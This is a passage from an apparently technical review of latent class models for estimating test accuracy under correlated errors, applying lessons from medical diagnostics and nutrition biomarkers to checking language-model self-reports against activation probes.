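Pamela Vacek added shared errors to the model in 1985 with a covariance term for each pair of tests. Among people with the disease, the chance that both tests are positive becomes

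P(+, + | present) = Se₁·Se₂ + *c*

where *c* is zero if the errors are independent. It can't exceed the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product, so two very accurate tests have little room to err together. People without the disease have a separate term of their own.

Allowing for related errors adds two unknowns for every pair of tests. Three tests then have 13 unknowns to estimate from seven numbers, even without terms for all three erring together. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, tried to get around this with an algorithm that holds the shared-error terms fixed while it estimates accuracy, then recalculates those terms, and repeats until the results settle. It needs reasonable starting values. In their simulations, it did better than a Bayesian method when the initial guesses about accuracy were wrong,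 but worse when the assumed dependence was wrong.

Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a more economical model in 1996. It gives each patient an unobserved trait, *u*, that affects several tests at once, such as the amount of bacteria in the sample. The chance of a positive result on test *k* for a patient with true status *d* is

P(+ | *d*, *u*) = Φ(*a* + *b*·*u*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *u* varies normally from patient to patient, *a* sets the test's general tendency to be positive and *b* sets how strongly the trait affects it. Statisticians call *u* a random effect. If all the tests in a group have the same *b*, the model needs only one more unknown than the independence model.

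Asselineau and colleagues fitted three latent class models: one with independent errors, one with a trait shared by all five tests, and one with a trait shared only by the three immunoenzymatic tests.

| Result | Observed | Independent errors | Trait shared by all five | Trait shared by the three similar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients negative on all tests | 522 | 519.6 | 521.2 | 522.1 |
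| Patients positive on all tests | 41 | 34.2 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| Improvement in Akaike criterion | | 0 | 17.6 | 29.6 |

The Akaike criterion favours models that fit the data closely and have fewer unknowns. The independence model predicted too few patients who were positive on every test, as expected if similar tests tend to succeed and fail together. The overall tests of fit all rejected the first two models, and none rejected the third, though its p-values were only just above the threshold. Checks on individual pairs of Campylobacter tests still found agreement that the third model did not explain in two of the pairs.

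Under the third model, 10.5% of the patients were infected, compared with the 9.0% that culture found. Culture had a sensitivity of 82.1% (95% confidence interval 70.2% to 90.1%). Ridascreen had a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 97.9%, and Premier had 97.2% and 99.1%. When the researchers used culture as the reference, all the other tests had lower sensitivity and specificity, and the share of their positive results that counted as correct was 12 to 18 percentage points lower. This drop is consistent with the model's estimates, under which about 65 patients were infected and culture missed about 12 of them. A test that found all 65 would have appeared to give about 12 false positives.

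The strength of the shared trait was 1.6, which corresponds to a strong correlation, about 0.72, between the underlying scores of two immunoenzymatic tests among patients with the same true status. The model uses the same correlation for all three pairs of tests, although the two laboratory assays may resemble each other more than either resembles the rapid test.

The researchers removed the three similar tests one at a time to see whether they had too much influence on the estimates. The estimates barely changed but became less precise. This is only mildly reassuring, because each analysis still included two of the similar tests. PCR and culture work differently from those tests, so they are better evidence that the three tests were detecting an infection.

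### When correcting makes things worse

The correction formulas used for the sentience classifiers assume independent errors. Suppose the hypothetical self-report and its first probe keep their error rates, but their errors have a covariance of 0.06 when the state is present and 0.03 when it is absent. Both measures then miss the state on 12% of the prompts where it is present, and both give a false positive on 4.5% of the prompts where it is absent. If the errors were independent, these rates would be 6% and 1.5%.

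| Self-report (T) | Probe (R) | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.1635 | 0.2025 |
| yes | no | 0.0865 | 0.0475 |
| no | yes | 0.1965 | 0.1575 |
| no | no | 0.5535 | 0.5925 |

With the new table, the results are:

| Method | Self-report's sensitivity | Self-report's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Probe treated as the truth | 0.56 | 0.93 |
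| Correction that assumes independent errors | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Here, correcting for the probe's errors makes the sensitivity estimate 19 points too high, while ignoring them makes it 4 points too low. The correction uses the probe's true error rates, so the overestimate comes only from the assumption about how the errors are related.

The self-report and the probe now have a covariance of 0.1125. The state accounts for 0.0735 of this and shared errors for the other 0.039, but the correction attributes all of it to the state. In the uncorrected figure, the probe's errors and the shared errors create opposite biases that nearly cancel. With half as much shared error, the uncorrected sensitivity would be about 9 points too low and the corrected sensitivity about 9 points too high.

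The errors in the example have a correlation of 0.34 when the state is present and 0.28 when it is absent. A correlation of 1 would mean that two tests misdiagnosed exactly the same individuals. The example's values are realistic for medical tests. From published data on animals and people of known status, Schoneberg and colleagues calculated correlations of 0.33 and 0.49 for two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs, and 0.18 and 0.17 for two tests for a parasitic worm in refugees.

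Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, concluded that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. In their simulations, the four blood tests shared errors with one another but not with the reference, which was a culture. The invented example differs because the self-report shares errors with the reference itself. Whether to correct a self-report for a probe's errors therefore depends on whether the two tend to fail on the same prompts.

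### Different models with an equally good fit

A researcher who suspects shared errors has to choose a model of them, and the data may not help much. NIH summarises the result of Albert and Dodd (2004), *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, as follows: the estimated error rates depend on the assumed dependence between tests, yet telling the competing models apart is generally close to impossible. For example, the researcher could attribute the shared errors to a normally distributed trait, or could assume that some patients are clear cases on which no test errs and that errors are independent among the rest. Asselineau and colleagues note a recommendation to use at least ten tests to distinguish such models, although they found differences with five.

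A study reanalysed by Keddie's team shows how much can depend on the choice. In 2004, researchers tested 320 patients with fever in northeast Thailand for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, using culture and four blood tests. The models below all assume that culture never gives a false positive, but they differ in where the blood tests may share errors.

| | Independent errors | Shared among the infected | Shared among the uninfected | Shared in both groups |
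|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of culture | 61% | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| Specificity of the ELISA blood test | 97% | 97% | 88% | 95% |
| Specificity of the IgG blood test | 76% | 74% | 62% | 65% |
| Patients positive on all five tests (69 observed) | 49 | 63 | 49 | 65 |
| Patients negative on all five tests (60 observed) | 55 | 50 | 62 | 58 |

The model with shared errors in both groups predicted best, but the two that allowed them in only one group did almost as well. Those two models' estimates of the sensitivity of culture differ by 14 points. One reproduces the number of patients with five positive results fairly well, and the other does the same for the number with five negative results, so a researcher who checked only one of these counts could have chosen either model, depending on the count.

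The 95% interval for culture's sensitivity is 59% to 97% in the model with shared errors among the uninfected, and 53% to 69% in the model that assumes independence. The narrower interval is not better evidence, because it leaves out the uncertainty about whether the errors are independent.

### What simulations show about estimation and detection

In simulated data the true error rates are known, so researchers can measure how far each model's estimates are from them. Keddie and colleagues simulated results for 500 people on five tests, with a prevalence of 50%. All five tests had a sensitivity of 65%, while specificity was 99% for culture and 90% for the four blood tests. The blood tests' errors were related among the infected, among the uninfected, in both groups or in neither, and the team created 1,000 datasets for each arrangement.

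When the blood tests shared errors among the infected, the independence model's 95% intervals contained the true specificity of culture, the one test whose errors were independent, in only 8.3% of datasets. They contained the blood tests' true sensitivity in about 80%. A model with the right dependence raised both figures to at least 95%. Allowing for shared errors among the infected when there were none increased the uncertainty by at most 2%, so Keddie's team advise doing so even if dependence is doubtful. Their most general model, which allowed for shared errors in both groups, failed to converge properly in 3% to 13% of datasets.

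Their simulated errors came from the same kind of random effect that their models assumed. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, also tried less convenient patterns. They compared the random-effects model with a multivariate probit model, which estimates a separate correlation for every pair of tests. Five tests form ten pairs, but the random-effects model has only five weights from which to produce all ten correlations:

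correlation of tests *i* and *j* = *bᵢ*·*bⱼ* / √[(1 + *bᵢ*²)(1 + *bⱼ*²)]

Cerullo's team simulated tests at a prevalence of 20%, with correlations among the diseased ranging from 0.10 to 0.65. Five weights can't reproduce that pattern. The table shows the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points. Ranges cover three choices of prior for the random-effects model.

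| Model | Sensitivities of 55–70%, 300 people | The same, 3,000 people | Sensitivities of 86–92.5%, 300 people | The same, 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate correlations, best prior | 8.8 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Independent errors | 12.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Random effects | 11.1–12.4 | 13.3–13.7 | 7.7–10.7 | 10.3–14.5 |

With 3,000 people, the random-effects model did worse than a model that assumed independence, and in most cases worse than it had done with 300. With more data, its estimates settled more firmly on the wrong structure. The model uses the same weights to fit the correlations and to calculate sensitivity and specificity, so forcing the weights to fit the correlations distorts the accuracy estimates. Modelling dependence therefore protects a study only if the model can represent the actual dependence.

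Many medical studies fit the independence model first, then look for pairs of tests that agree more than it predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, checked whether this works. They simulated four tests, of which only tests 1 and 2 had related errors, and only among people with the disease. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and strength of dependence.

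The most common check, a plot of leftover correlations, flagged the pair of tests with correlated errors in 12.1% of datasets. It flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, in 64.9%. When the correlation between the errors rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the check flagged the correct pair less often (9.2% of datasets instead of 15.3%) and tests 3 and 4 more often (74.3% instead of 54.8%).

This happens because the independence model tends to fit the pair of tests that agrees most. In one setting where all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people and every other pair agreed on 82%. The model could explain the extra agreement only by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2. It predicted 86% agreement for that pair, close to the true figure, but 79% for tests 3 and 4, so the misfit appeared in a pair whose errors were unrelated. The check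 worked as intended in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two, but there the independence model's estimates were already roughly unbiased.

Across all settings, the model overestimated the sensitivities of the related tests by a median of 9.4 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, that share fell to about 5%. The plots showed some problem in 74.3% of datasets, so a clean result is weak evidence of independence. A poor fit is a reason to distrust the estimates, but knowledge of how the tests work is a better guide to which ones share errors. Asselineau's team chose their final model this way, grouping the tests that detect antigens.

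### Priors that decide the answer

In 1995 Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal described a Bayesian way to estimate error rates when the data alone can't determine them. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each error rate is before the data are considered, and then gives more weight to rates that fit the data better. Dendukuri and Joseph extended the approach in 2001 to tests whose errors are related, using both covariance terms and random effects.

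If several values fit equally well, the data can't change their relative weights, and the prior decides between them. The invented table with shared errors shows how this works. Suppose that researchers know the probe's sensitivity and specificity but not the error covariance. If *s* is the average error covariance over all prompts, the table implies

Se(T) = 0.786 − *s* / 0.21

The true *s* is 0.039, which gives a sensitivity of 0.60 for the self-report. A researcher whose prior places *s* between 0.02 and 0.06 will conclude that the sensitivity is between 0.50 and 0.69. Running more prompts would not narrow that range.

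Priors can also contain more information than their users intend. Cerullo and colleagues examined a prior that Dendukuri and Joseph had recommended as a vague default. It makes each weight *b* equally likely to take any value from 0 to 5, which implies a median correlation of 0.78 between tests, with a 95% range from 0.05 to 0.95. In a small study, an estimate of strongly related errors could be largely due to this prior. The prior in Keddie's simulations implied a median correlation of 0.23.

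Readers can judge such an analysis only if they know what went into it. STARD-BLCM, a checklist that Kostoulas and colleagues published in 2017, sets out what to report. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues guidelines for health research, includes it. The checklist adapts an older one for accuracy studies, STARD, to Bayesian latent class models. Analysts must disclose:

- what each test detects, and what condition the latent class therefore represents
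- the populations, the structure of the model and its assumptions, including whether the tests are conditionally independent
- the prior distributions and where they came from
- the cross-classified test results, which allow others to fit a different model

A study of Coxiella infection in Indian cattle and buffaloes, *Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, combined two tests for the bacterium's DNA with one for antibodies, which can remain after the bacterium has gone. The researchers counted an animal as infected if the bacterium had ever persisted long enough to cause a detectable immune response, so a negative DNA result from a recovered animal would count as wrong.

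Disclosing an assumption also lets readers object to it. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study of typhoid in Nairobi, followed the checklist and stated that its tests were conditionally independent because they had different targets. But two of the three tests detect the patient's antibodies, so both might miss someone with a weak immune response. With three tests on one population, the study had no degrees of freedom left to check the assumption.

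### Several probes on the same activations

Probes take little compute to train, so a researcher with one self-report and one probe could easily add a second probe and solve the seven equations. But two probes trained on the same labelled texts are likely to pick up the same errors from mislabelled examples and misleading correlates. Probes on neighbouring layers of the model also read much of the same information. Such probes are more like the three immunoenzymatic tests than like culture and PCR.

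The invented example with two probes shows the effect. The self-report's errors are now independent of the probes' errors, but the probes' errors are correlated with each other. A researcher who assumes independence throughout would obtain these estimates:

| Correlation between the probes' errors | Self-report's sensitivity | Self-report's specificity | Each probe's sensitivity and specificity |
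|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all estimates correct) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Each row fits its data perfectly. The more the probes err together, the more accurate they seem and the less accurate the self-report seems. In the last row, the second probe is an exact copy of the first. The model estimates that both probes are perfect, and the self-report gets the same scores as if the researcher had treated a single probe as the truth. Schoneberg and colleagues describe the same danger when a laboratory runs one antibody test on two kinds of sample alongside a more accurate test that detects the pathogen directly, because the matching antibody results make the more accurate test look worse.

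The bias goes in the opposite direction if the self-report shares errors with a probe, as in the earlier example, where the self-report's estimated sensitivity rose to 0.79. In a real study both kinds of shared error may be present, and a researcher who doesn't know their sizes can't tell whether the self-report is better or worse than estimated.

Adding more probes of the same kind helps little. If every pair of *n* equally accurate probes has an error correlation of ρ, averaging their results reduces the error as much as

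*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent probes would. At a correlation of 0.5, ten probes are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Ten probes would still add ten columns to the data and more than a thousand possible patterns, which could make a latent class model's estimates look very precise.

*Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* offers a better way to handle this. It evaluates four algorithms that identify pneumonia in the same hospital records, using evidence such as diagnostic codes, the stated reason for treatment and radiology. The researchers began with a model that treats the algorithms' errors as independent, then added shared-error terms for the pairs most likely to need them, such as codes and treatment reasons. Probes could naturally be grouped by training labels, layer or fitting method. Kaiser and Enderby's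 three truth classifiers would form one group because they were all trained on the same questions. A random effect for each group could account for errors common to its members, although Cerullo's results suggest allowing the correlations within a group to vary.

Even a good statistical model of the probes and the self-report can't identify an error they all share, because no other measure would contradict it. A few cases with a known answer may help more than another probe. In a follow-up to their 2004 paper, Albert and Dodd studied what changes when researchers know the true status of some patients. According to NIH's summary, knowing it for even a small percentage of patients made the estimated error rates insensitive to what researchers assumed about the dependence between tests. For self-reports, the cases with known answers would need to resemble the remaining prompts, since a probe's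 errors on easy or artificial examples may be related to the self-report's errors in a different way.

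## Activation labels that the prompt alone can predict

The prompt is the most likely source of errors shared by a self-report and a probe, because both respond to its words. A series of experiments on moral and immoral sentences shows how much the words can explain.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which people watch a signal computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it. In the version for language models, the prompt lists example sentences, each paired with a label, 0 or 1, that the researchers calculated from the model's own activations on that sentence. The model then has to predict the label of a new sentence.

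The sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of first-person descriptions of right and wrong behaviour. To label each sentence, Li and colleagues averaged the activations at one layer over its tokens, measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and divided the results into two groups. One direction came from a linear probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, numbered in order of decreasing variation. Most of these components had little or no overlap with the moral direction and no clear meaning. The prompt didn't describe the direction, so the model could learn it only from the examples.

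Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels better when it was given more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on the early principal components than on the later ones. Its performance still fell well short of a theoretical upper limit. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and report their own activations, but only within a "metacognitive space" that has far fewer dimensions than the activations.

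The design avoids the usual problem of probe error because the target is the probe's reading rather than the state the probe is meant to detect. The reference standard is therefore correct by definition. But a model could still predict the reading without any access to its activations.

### What a list of words can predict

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the experiment with two controls. In one, they shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The resulting arbitrary direction still gives every sentence a label, which a model with access to its activations could in principle predict. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did much better than chance on the original labels, but on the arbitrary direction their accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. The Llama prompts contained fewer examples than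 the activations have dimensions, which could have made an arbitrary direction impossible to learn, so the researchers ran a longer version on a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts. They got the same result.

This control is not decisive, because Li and colleagues could reply that an arbitrary direction lies outside the space a model can report on. They had already found that models do worse on directions without a clear meaning.

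The other control raises an objection that is harder to answer. Before a model's first layer, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears. Singh and colleagues averaged the embeddings in each sentence. The average reflects which words the sentence contains but not their order or context. They trained a linear classifier to predict the activation labels from these averages. Given as many examples as the model, the classifier predicted the labels derived from the first principal component at least as well as the model did, and results for other components were similar. The "metacognitive space" may therefore consist largely of directions whose labels are easy to predict from the wording.

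The comparison depends on the classifier being simple. A model's activations follow from its prompt by a fixed calculation, so anyone who repeats the calculation can predict every label perfectly. Under Song and colleagues' definition, an outsider may use no more computation than the model, and a linear classifier on averaged embeddings needs far less. Singh and colleagues' result means the original success doesn't require privileged access. They don't claim that the models use the same shortcut as the classifier, or that no version of the experiment could demonstrate privileged access.

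### Labels for conflicting beliefs

A more complicated label gave a similar result. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked what the capital is. To measure how strongly each answer was present in the activations while the model reasoned, they copied an activation into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the continuation mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of layers and positions at which the continuation mentioned it.

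The researchers sorted these scores into low, middle and high categories. They gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the category for other questions. Singh and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of just two names, either the subject and the false answer (France and New York) or the two competing answers (Paris and New York). The classifiers received neither the question nor the false claim. The table gives the share of correct predictions. Random guessing would score 0.33.

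| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier on the subject and the false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on the two competing answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are. Earlier work has linked name frequency to how well models recall a fact and how readily they accept a prompt that contradicts it.

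This comparison is less even than the one with moral sentences, because the classifiers trained on 450 questions and the models had only 30. It shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels this well, but not that a model could learn to use that information from 30 examples. A model does already have a lot of information about which names are common, though.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by having each model predict the other's labels as well as its own, using only questions on which the two models' scores differed. Both models did better on their own labels, which a cue that both can use equally well would not easily explain. But the two models may be familiar with different names. If each model bases its predictions on its familiarity with a name, it will do better on its own labels without monitoring any conflict between beliefs.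 Running the input-only classifiers on the same subset of questions would be a stricter test.

### Why probes and self-reports share errors

Suppose researchers train a probe for fear on frightening and calm texts. The training labels describe the texts, so the probe may detect the topic. The model learned to talk about fear from human writing, in which people in danger usually say they are afraid. If a prompt describes a family trapped in a sinking car and then asks the model how it feels, the probe may give a positive result and the model may say it is frightened, whatever the model's latent state.

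Probes and self-reports depend on the same activations, so anything that disturbs those activations can change both measures, even if the text stays the same. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) observed such a shift in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. They told four models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score, without explaining how it was calculated. In some sessions the score rewarded a positive reading on a sentiment probe, in others a negative one, and in the rest it was random. After each turn, the researchers asked the model whether the sentence was positive or negative.

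At the middle layer, both the probe's readings and the models' answers became more positive over the session under all three kinds of score, regardless of which reading the score rewarded. The sentence never changed, so something about the lengthening conversation must have moved both measures. The models were judging a sentence, not their own mood, but mood ratings could drift in the same way. A researcher who saw only that both measures rose might think each confirmed the other.

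### When the latent class is the topic

The hidden condition a latent class model estimates may be the topic of the prompt. In the invented example below, 400 of 1,000 prompts are frightening. The self-report and the probe are each positive on 80% of the frightening prompts and 10% of the calm ones. Both respond only to the topic, and for a given topic, their errors are independent.

| Self-report (T) | Probe (R) | Frightening prompts | Calm prompts | All prompts |
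|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 256 | 6 | 262 |
| yes | no | 64 | 54 | 118 |
| no | yes | 64 | 54 | 118 |
| no | no | 16 | 486 | 502 |
| Total | | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The two measures agree on 76% of prompts and have a correlation of 0.50. If the researchers add a second probe that behaves like the first, they can solve the equations for three tests. The solution fits perfectly and gives a prevalence of 40%, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for every measure. These figures correctly describe how well each measure detects the prompt's topic. But if the latent state is present on a tenth of the frightening prompts and a tenth of the calm ones, the self-report has a true sensitivity of 38% and a specificity of 62%, so it detects the state no better than chance.

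Suppose instead that frightening texts always put the model in the state and calm ones never do. The estimates would then be right, but the three columns of results would be exactly the same, so we can't use them to distinguish the two cases.

Pepe and Janes raised this problem for medical tests in 2007, in the paper that solved the equations for three tests. They concluded that the estimates have no basis when conditional independence fails. They argued that the estimates have no clinical interpretation unless analysts justify their assumptions about dependence, starting from a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how each test produces its result. The standard fitting algorithm shows why, because it uses the test results but no information about the disease itself. It gives each patient a probability of having the disease, recalculates the error rates as if those probabilities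 were correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Some medical studies are more exposed to this objection than others. *Highly Accurate Chimeric Proteins for the Serological Diagnosis of Chronic Chagas Disease* used four similar antigen tests to define a latent class and treated it as the gold standard. If antibodies to some other parasite caused false positives on all four tests, the gold standard would contain the same mistake. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* combined a genital PCR test, a visual examination and a search for parasite eggs in urine. The researchers acknowledge that the urine test mainly detects egg excretion rather than genital disease, but they included it because the same infection causes both. The class they estimated could therefore be the genital disease, the underlying infection or something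 in between.

Defenders of latent class analysis reply that the alternatives are also flawed. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, a study of tuberculosis outside the lungs, points out that simple two-by-two tables give imperfect estimates of accuracy. So do composite reference standards, which combine several test results by a fixed rule. A latent class model can at least use what researchers know about each test. In the simulations by Keddie and colleagues, wrongly assuming independence did less harm than treating a flawed test as perfect, which supports this defence.

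Another defence is to check the statistical model against the data. *Validation of a New Test for Schistosoma haematobium* tested whether a single yes-or-no variable could account for the correlations between three tests. This check can show that one variable is not enough, but when one is enough, it can't identify what that variable is. In the invented example, the model would pass because the topic fully accounts for the correlations.

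The better defence relies on knowledge of how the tests work, as Pepe and Janes require. Culture needs living bacteria and PCR needs their DNA, so when the two agree, there is good reason to think the patient is infected. Researchers have no comparable account of how a latent state such as fear would produce a probe reading, and they know several ways a frightening text could produce the same reading without fear.

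### Holding the text fixed

If the prompt stays the same while the model's internal state changes, the prompt can't explain a change in the report. Steinmetz Yalon's team tested their belief labels this way, keeping the prompt fixed and injecting an activation that encoded the false answer. Gemma then predicted a "high" dominance for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and a "low" one in 20%, down from 54%. Its predictions for the true answer moved in the opposite direction. Injecting an unrelated belief made little difference, so the effect was not a general reaction to injection.

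This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures, because a classifier that sees only the text would have made the same prediction both times. Singh and colleagues still doubt that it shows monitoring, because if the model predicts the label from the two names, injecting one of them will disturb that calculation too.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call the general problem causal bypassing. It occurs when an intervention changes both the state and the report, but the report doesn't depend on the state. For example, training a model to take risks may also teach it to describe itself as a risk-taker, and it might keep doing so even if it lost its preference for risk. Morris and Plunkett recommend interventions that could not plausibly produce a correct report except through the state. They admit that judging plausibility relies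 on intuition, because no intervention is precise enough to change one state and nothing else. Singh's team also found that some prompts can lead a model to report an injection that never took place.

Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection*. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on information that is merely correlated with it, and training on interventions reduces this reliance. That makes sense if the interventions break the correlation. When experimenters change the signal but not the correlated information, a report based on that information becomes wrong, and training can correct it. Training only on undisturbed activations provides no such correction, because the signal and the correlated information still vary together. Accuracy on ordinary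 prompts is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a self-report will be once the usual correlations change, as they may in the unfamiliar situations where researchers most want to rely on self-reports.

Tests that fix the text have also weakened claims that models can control their activations. When Li and colleagues asked a model to produce a given label, it could write any sentence. Aoki and colleagues point out that it could have copied the pattern in the examples and written something obviously kind. When they fixed one sentence for the whole session, they found only small effects that varied between models and datasets. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) found that when models wrote freely, other models moved a model's readings as much as the model itself did. With the text fixed, only three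 of ten models showed an effect, and it was small.

Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the intervention the same and changing the text. Konrad, in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, asked three open models about emotion-like states under interventions on their activations. When the prompt included example answers that belonged to a different intervention, the models' reports shifted towards those answers. Wording that explicitly tied the question to the right intervention reduced the shift. If a self-report changes with the examples while the state stays fixed, it partly reflects the prompt.

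### Adjusting for what the text predicts

Researchers can't always intervene, and most comparisons of probes with self-reports use ordinary prompts. They could still train a classifier on the input embeddings and ask whether the self-report and the probe agree more than the text predicts. If *X* is the text classifier's output, the partial correlation removes the part of the agreement that *X* explains:

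corr(T, R | *X*) = [corr(T, R) − corr(T, *X*)·corr(R, *X*)] / √[(1 − corr(T, *X*)²)(1 − corr(R, *X*)²)]

In the invented example, the self-report and the probe each have a correlation of 0.71 with the topic. The product of these two correlations is 0.50, which equals the correlation between the self-report and the probe, so the partial correlation controlling for topic is zero. The table also shows this, since the two measures are unrelated within each kind of prompt.

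The adjustment works so well because *X* identifies the topic perfectly. If the text classifier were right on only 80% of the frightening prompts and 80% of the calm ones, the partial correlation would be 0.39. Most of the agreement would remain after the adjustment, even though all of it comes from the topic. A classifier on averaged embeddings can easily miss a topic that depends on word order or context, so agreement that remains after adjusting for its output is weak evidence of access to a latent state.

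The adjustment can also remove real agreement between the measures. If frightening texts put the model in the state, the topic is a cause of the state as well as a source of error. If the topic determined the state completely, adjusting for it would leave a correlation of zero between two good measures. A more powerful text classifier increases this risk, because the prompt determines the activations and any state they contain. Researchers would do better to adjust for specific features of the text that they have reason to think mislead both measures, such as alarming vocabulary, than for everything a classifier can extract.

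Adjustment also removes variation that other methods need. Hui and Walter's method requires each measure to have the same error rates in every group, so splitting the prompts by topic would not work if both measures respond to the topic. With three measures, a researcher could instead solve the equations separately for the frightening and the calm prompts, which allows the error rates to differ between them. Within each group, the measures' errors would still have to be independent, and the state would have to vary.

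### Probes with different training

Training two probes on different texts, labelled by different people, prevents the same labelling mistakes from affecting both. But if both sets of texts pair the state with the same topic, both probes may learn to detect the topic instead. The training texts for a fear probe could include frightening stories told by a calm narrator and dull ones told by a terrified narrator, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting the topic alone. But it might then learn to detect the narrator's fear, which is still a property of the text.

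Control probes can show how much of the agreement between a probe and a model's self-reports can be explained without a latent state. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probing and other methods can produce plausible results even on neural networks with random weights. Different words still produce different activations in such a network, so a probe can pick up the topic. If a fear probe trained on a random network agrees with a model's self-reports as closely as a probe trained on the model itself, the agreement gives no reason to think that either measure reflects the model's state. A probe trained on shuffled labels provides a lower baseline, since any agreement it has with the self-reports arises by chance or from very general properties of the activations.

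Suppose the researchers in the invented example replace the second probe with one that doesn't respond to the topic. Its correlations with the other two measures drop to zero, so the equations for three tests no longer have a unique solution. This would suggest that the self-report and the first probe may have only the topic in common. But a new probe that detected nothing would also produce zero correlations. To rule that out, the researchers would have to test the new probe on cases where they know whether the state is present.

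## Self-reported diet checked against biomarkers

A third measure is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the other two. For a few parts of the diet, nutrition researchers have such a measure in biomarkers, the chemical traces of food in the body. They used to check one dietary questionnaire against another answered by the same people. When they compared both with biomarkers, the questionnaires proved less accurate than their agreement had suggested. Intake is a graded quantity, like most ratings and probe scores, so the methods carry over to language models with little change.

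### The OPEN study

The US National Cancer Institute ran the Observing Protein and Energy Nutrition (OPEN) study from September 1999 to March 2000. It enrolled 484 men and women aged 40 to 69 from Montgomery County, Maryland. Participants twice completed a food frequency questionnaire, which asks how often a person usually eats each item on a long list. They also gave two 24-hour recalls, in which an interviewer asks about everything the person ate and drank the day before.

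The biomarker for energy was doubly labelled water, which contains heavy isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only as water, but the oxygen also leaves in carbon dioxide. The difference between the two rates of loss shows how much carbon dioxide a person has produced, and so how much energy they have burned. If their weight is stable, they must have eaten about the same amount. The biomarker for protein was nitrogen in urine collected over 24 hours. *Uses and limitations of statistical accounting for random error correlations* (Kaaks, Ferrari and colleagues, 2002) explains that about 80% of the nitrogen people eat leaves the body in urine, and that nearly all the nitrogen they eat comes from protein.

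Subar, Kipnis and colleagues (2003) reported in *Using intake biomarkers to evaluate the extent of dietary misreporting* how far the average answers fell short of the biomarkers. The ranges cover the two occasions.

| | 24-hour recalls | Food frequency questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, men | 12–14% | 31–36% |
| Energy, women | 16–20% | 34–38% |
| Protein, men | 11–12% | 30–34% |
| Protein, women | 11–15% | 27–32% |

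*Enhancing Capacity for Food and Nutrient Intake Assessment in Population Sciences Research* reports that heavier participants under-reported more, as did people who ate more. These differences can distort how the questionnaire ranks people, whereas the ranking would stay correct if everyone left out a third of their food. Kaaks and colleagues divide this kind of error into person-specific bias, which shifts a person's answers the same way every time, and noise, which changes from one occasion to the next. Averaging many recalls reduces the noise but not the bias.

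Nutrition researchers summarise the damage in an attenuation factor, λ, which describes how much a link between diet and disease shrinks when they use reported intake in place of true intake:

observed relative risk = (true relative risk)^λ

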